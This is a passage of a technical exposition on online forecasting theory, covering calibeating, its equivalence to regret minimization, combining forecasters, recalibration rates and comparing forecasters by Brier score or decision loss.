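| Fixed number, based on context only | 0.54389 | 0.66294 |
| About (log T)³, based on context only | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three, based on context and forecast | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The exact rate is unknown when the number of context groups grows with T but more slowly than (log T)³. Running a separate copy for each combination of groups won't settle it, because even log₂ T groups can have T combinations, which is one for every day.

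## Calibeating: correcting a forecaster without losing skill

Hedging guarantees calibration, but it doesn't use what the forecaster knows about the weather. Suppose it always rains on odd days and never on even days, and a forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. Hedging could make this forecaster calibrated, but the new forecasts might no longer distinguish odd days from even days.

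Once the record is complete, the forecasts are easy to correct, because replacing each one with the frequency of rain in its bin leaves only the refinement score. But nobody knows those frequencies while forecasting, and they may drift over time.

In their 2023 paper, Foster and Hart asked whether someone could make the same gain day by day. Each day this person, whom we can call the corrector, hears the original forecast and announces their own before seeing the weather. The corrector "calibeats" the original forecaster if

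corrector's Brier score ≤ original Brier score − original calibration term + an amount that shrinks to zero

for every sequence of weather and every sequence of original forecasts. The first two terms on the right add up to the original refinement score, so that is the corrector's target. Dawid thought it incoherent for forecasters to correct themselves in this way, but a listener may do it, and the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

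### Announce the frequency so far

In the simplest procedure, when the original forecaster says 30%, for example, the corrector announces the frequency of rain on earlier days with a 30% forecast. The first time the forecaster uses a number, the corrector can announce any forecast.

In the odd-and-even climate, a corrector who starts each bin with 50% has a squared error of 0.25 on each of the first two days. From then on they say 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and make no further errors. The original forecaster's total squared error grows by 0.0625 every day, so the corrector's total is lower from the ninth day on. The corrector uses the original forecasts only to sort the days into bins, so the labels "red day" and "blue day" would work just as well.

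To see why the procedure works in general, take the nth day in some bin. Let m be the frequency of rain on the bin's previous n − 1 days and a today's outcome. The corrector announces m, so their squared error is (a − m)². The bin's part of the target is the sum of squared distances between the outcomes and their average, and today's outcome raises that sum by

(1 − 1/n) × (a − m)²

We can check this by shifting all the values so that m = 0, which makes the new average a/n. The sum of squared distances from the average equals the sum of squares minus n times the squared average, so it rises by a² − n(a/n)² = a² − a²/n.

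The corrector therefore falls behind the target by only 1/n of the day's squared error. Here are the first five days of a 30% bin, assuming the corrector keeps the original 30% forecast on the first day.

| Day in bin | Weather | Announced | Squared error | Rise in target | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | 30% | 0.490 | 0 | 0.490 |
| 2 | dry | 100% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | dry | 50% | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
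| 4 | wet | 33% | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 5 | dry | 50% | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.050 |

The rises add up to 1.2, which is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6, as it should be after two wet days out of five.

No squared error exceeds 1, so the extra error in a bin with k days is at most 1 + ½ + … + 1/k, or at most 1 + ln k. If the original forecaster uses N different numbers over T days, the total is largest when the bins are equal in size. The corrector's Brier score therefore exceeds the target by at most

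N × (1 + ln(T/N)) / T

which is of order (log T)/T for a fixed N.

### A hundred days are too few

On the 100-day record, the target is 0.2322, compared with the original 0.238, so the possible gain is 0.0058. Each bin has 50 days, and 1 + ½ + … + 1/50 is about 4.5, so the guarantee allows the corrector to miss the target by up to 0.09, about 15 times the possible gain.

The corrector typically does better than the guarantee but still worse than the original forecaster. If the wet and dry days in each bin come in random order and the corrector starts each bin with a forecast of 50%, the average excess is about 0.026, which gives the corrector a Brier score of about 0.258. If the bins kept the same frequencies, the corrector would need about 600 days to score better than the forecaster.

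Much of the early error comes from overconfident forecasts, like the 100% on the second day in the table. Foster and Hart reduce it by moving each forecast slightly towards 50%. After r wet days out of n in the bin, the corrected forecast is (r + ½)/(n + 1). This divides the worst-case excess by four, to about 0.0225 on the 100-day record. If the frequencies stay the same, it guarantees an improvement after about 530 days.

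No corrector can do much better than the softened procedure. Suppose the original forecaster says 50% every day, and the adversary draws a chance of rain from a distribution concentrated around 50% and keeps it fixed. After n days, a corrector's estimate of that chance has an expected squared error of at least about 1/(4n), which adds to the next day's expected loss. Over T days, these errors add up to about ¼ ln T. For long records, this lower bound matches the softened procedure's guarantee, including the constant.

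The corrector also needs the original forecaster to repeat forecasts. If the forecast is different every day, each bin contains one day and the refinement score is zero. No one can match that score if each day's weather is as random as a fair coin flip.

### The link to regret

Learning theorists had long studied the corrector's problem within a single bin. They define a forecaster's regret as the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best constant forecast, chosen in hindsight. (The regrets in Foster and Vohra's calibration proof instead compared one particular forecast with another.) Regret minimization means keeping regret as small as possible against every sequence of outcomes.

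*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibeating and regret minimization have the same minimax rates. It was presented at COLT, a learning theory conference.

One half of the proof shows how to turn any regret-minimizing method into a corrector, by running a separate copy of the method for each of the N numbers the original forecaster uses. The best constant forecast within a bin is the bin's frequency, so the regret in each bin is exactly the amount by which the corrector misses that bin's part of the target. If the method's regret over T days is at most α(T), where α grows ever more slowly, the total regret across bins is at most N × α(T/N). Foster and Hart's procedure is the special case in which the method always announces the best constant forecast so far.

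For the other half, the adversary has the original forecaster rotate through N numbers and sets an independent regret problem in each bin. What the corrector learns in one bin doesn't help in another, so the corrector's total regret is at least N times the smallest possible regret for T/N days.

Known results about regret now carry over to other losses. Chen and colleagues consider proper losses, such as the Brier score, for which honest forecasts minimize the expected loss. For the Brier score and the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome), the total excess is of order N log T. For bounded proper losses in general, the best possible guarantee with yes/no events is of order √(NT).

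The traveller's umbrella decision shows where the square root comes from. Suppose carrying the umbrella is half as bad as getting wet, and a fair coin decides the weather. Every strategy then has an average loss of half a soaking a day. Choosing the better of "always carry" and "never carry" in hindsight reduces the total loss by about 0.2√T soakings on average, or 20 over 10,000 days. A small change in the forecast can reverse the traveller's decision, so small errors in estimating the frequency increase the loss more than they do under the Brier score.

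Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026), in *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, found the link to regret independently. They also gave a single algorithm whose regret is of order log T for a family of losses at once, including the Brier score and the log loss. Forecasting the plain frequency so far fails for the log loss, because after one dry day the forecast is 0%, and if it then rains, the loss is infinite.

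### Several forecasters at once

A corrector may want to calibeat many forecasters at once. Foster and Hart group the days by the combination of forecasts and announce how often the event has occurred so far on days with today's combination. Splitting bins never raises the refinement score, so this method beats every forecaster in the long run. But ten forecasters who each use 11 numbers have about 26 billion possible combinations, and the corrector may never see the same one twice. Foster and Hart also gave more complex methods with smaller errors, and *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) reduced the dependence on the number of forecasters to logarithmic, although its error grew like T^(3/4).

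Chen and colleagues run a separate corrector for each forecaster and then combine the correctors' forecasts with a standard method for following expert advice. For the Brier score, one such method is to announce a weighted average of these forecasts and, after each day, multiply each corrector's weight by e^(−L/2), where L is that corrector's squared error that day. With M forecasters, the total squared error is then at most 2 ln M above the best corrector's.

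For ten forecasters who each choose from 11 numbers over a million days, correcting adds at most 137 to the total squared error and combining adds at most 5, so the final Brier score is within 0.00015 of the best refinement score among the ten. Chen and colleagues also proved that the general rate, log M + N log T, is the best possible.

Sorting by combinations of forecasts can still improve predictions when there are few combinations. Suppose two forecasters toss separate coins to choose between 49% and 51%, and it happens to rain exactly when they agree. Each has a refinement score of about 0.25, so the method of Chen and colleagues guarantees only a score of about 0.25. Someone who sorts the days by both forecasts soon predicts the weather perfectly.

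### Correcting and staying calibrated

A corrector who calibeats a forecaster may still be badly calibrated. The corrector's forecasts are running frequencies such as 1/2, 2/5 and 3/7, which seldom repeat, so many of the corrector's own bins contain a single day. A second corrector could then calibeat the first, and so on.

Foster and Hart stop this regress by running a separate hedging procedure for each original forecast. On days when the original forecaster says 30%, the corrector hedges using only the record of earlier 30% days. If the corrector says 40% on some of these days, it rains on about 40% of them, and the same holds for every other pair of original and new forecasts. The new forecasts are therefore calibrated overall, and their Brier score is close to the refinement score for the pairs, which is never above the original forecaster's refinement score. The corrector must randomize,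 as any guarantee of ordinary calibration requires, but a deterministic version achieves continuous calibration.

Keeping a record for every pair slows learning. With the best choice of grid, the total squared error can exceed the target by order N^(2/3) × T^(1/3), up to logarithms, instead of N log T. Chen and colleagues reduced this excess to order N log T for yes/no events. However, their bound on the cumulative calibration error is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms, instead of the usual T^(2/3). They asked whether a corrector could achieve the best known rates for both errors.

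### The price of recalibration

*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, July 2026) answered a related question, in which the corrector must become calibrated without making the original Brier score much worse, but doesn't have to improve it. For a target ε, the average calibration error must be at most ε and the Brier score at most ε² above the original. Rounding to a grid with spacing ε would increase the Brier score by about the same amount.

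Hu and colleagues proved that this takes on the order of 1/ε³ days, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Earlier methods needed on the order of 1/ε⁸ days, and then 1/ε⁴. For ε = 1%, 1/ε³ is a million days, ignoring constants.

Calibration alone takes fewer days. The bounds of T^0.54389 and T^0.66294 on its cumulative error mean that a forecaster needs somewhere between 1/ε^2.19 and 1/ε^2.97 days to bring the average error down to ε. Even the larger figure is slightly below the 1/ε³ days needed to keep another forecaster's skill as well.

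The lower bound uses almost the same adversary as the three-group bound for multicalibration. The chances of rain are about ε apart, and the original forecasts equal the true chances. Repeating these forecasts does not increase the Brier score, but random variation in the outcomes across about 1/ε bins adds up to a calibration error of about √(T/ε) days.

A corrector can offset this luck only by departing from the true chances. A departure of d adds d² to the day's expected squared error, and the Brier score may rise by at most ε², so the average departure can be at most ε. For ε = 1%, the allowed rise is 0.0001, while forecasting 50% every day would raise the score by about 0.02. Departures can therefore offset at most εT days of luck, and the calibration target can still be met with another εT left over. Hu and colleagues also show that, within this allowance, regrouping the days can't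 reduce the luck by more than a constant factor. Therefore √(T/ε) can be at most of order εT, so T must be at least of order 1/ε³.

Their method draws each forecast at random from two neighbouring grid values. It sets the probability of each value so that a weighted sum of the calibration error and the loss relative to the original forecast stays small whichever outcome occurs, and it shifts weight towards whichever of the two is missing its target. All the weight starts on the loss, because the calibration target leaves more room for the error that adjusting the weights adds.

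Combining this with Foster and Hart's procedure gives a corrector who is also calibrated. The corrector first replaces each original forecast with the frequency so far, then recalibrates the result. If the original forecaster uses at most about 1/ε numbers, the corrector needs on the order of 1/ε³ days, up to a logarithmic factor, to achieve a calibration error of ε and a Brier score within ε² of the target. Earlier methods needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ days. Hu and colleagues present this as a positive answer to Chen and colleagues' question. The result matches both rates when N is about T^(1/3), but for a forecaster who uses only a few numbers, the guaranteed excess in total squared error still grows like T^(1/3) rather than log T.

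### Choosing a score

Foster and Hart conclude that we should test experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone, because an ignorant forecaster can eliminate the calibration score by hedging, but not the refinement score.

The calibration term matters to a traveller passing through, who hears too few forecasts to learn how to correct them. A firm that will use the same forecaster for years can correct the calibration error, so it should prefer the forecaster with the lower refinement score, even if that forecaster's Brier score is currently worse. Comparing refinement scores is fair only if both forecasters cover the same days and have many days in each bin.

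A lower Brier score doesn't make a forecaster better for every purpose. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and carrying an umbrella is half as bad as getting wet. Both forecasters in this table are calibrated.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Traveller's daily loss, in soakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on half the days, 70% on the rest | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| B | 0% on a tenth of days, 100% on a tenth, 50% on the rest | 0.20 | 0.45 |

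B has the better Brier score, but the traveller is better off with A, because B's 50% forecasts don't help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Anyone with a particular decision to make should compare forecasters by the losses from that decision.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that this problem affects calibeating but not calibration. If the calibration term tends to zero, so does the corresponding term for every bounded proper loss. But a forecaster can calibeat another under the Brier score without doing so under a different loss, as B does with A.

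Their remedy is the corrector who hedges separately for each original forecast. B would fail this stricter standard, because it rains less than half the time on the days when B says 50% and A says 30%. A corrector who meets the standard calibeats the original forecaster under every bounded proper loss at once. Listeners can then ignore the original forecasts without losing anything in the long run, whatever decision they face.
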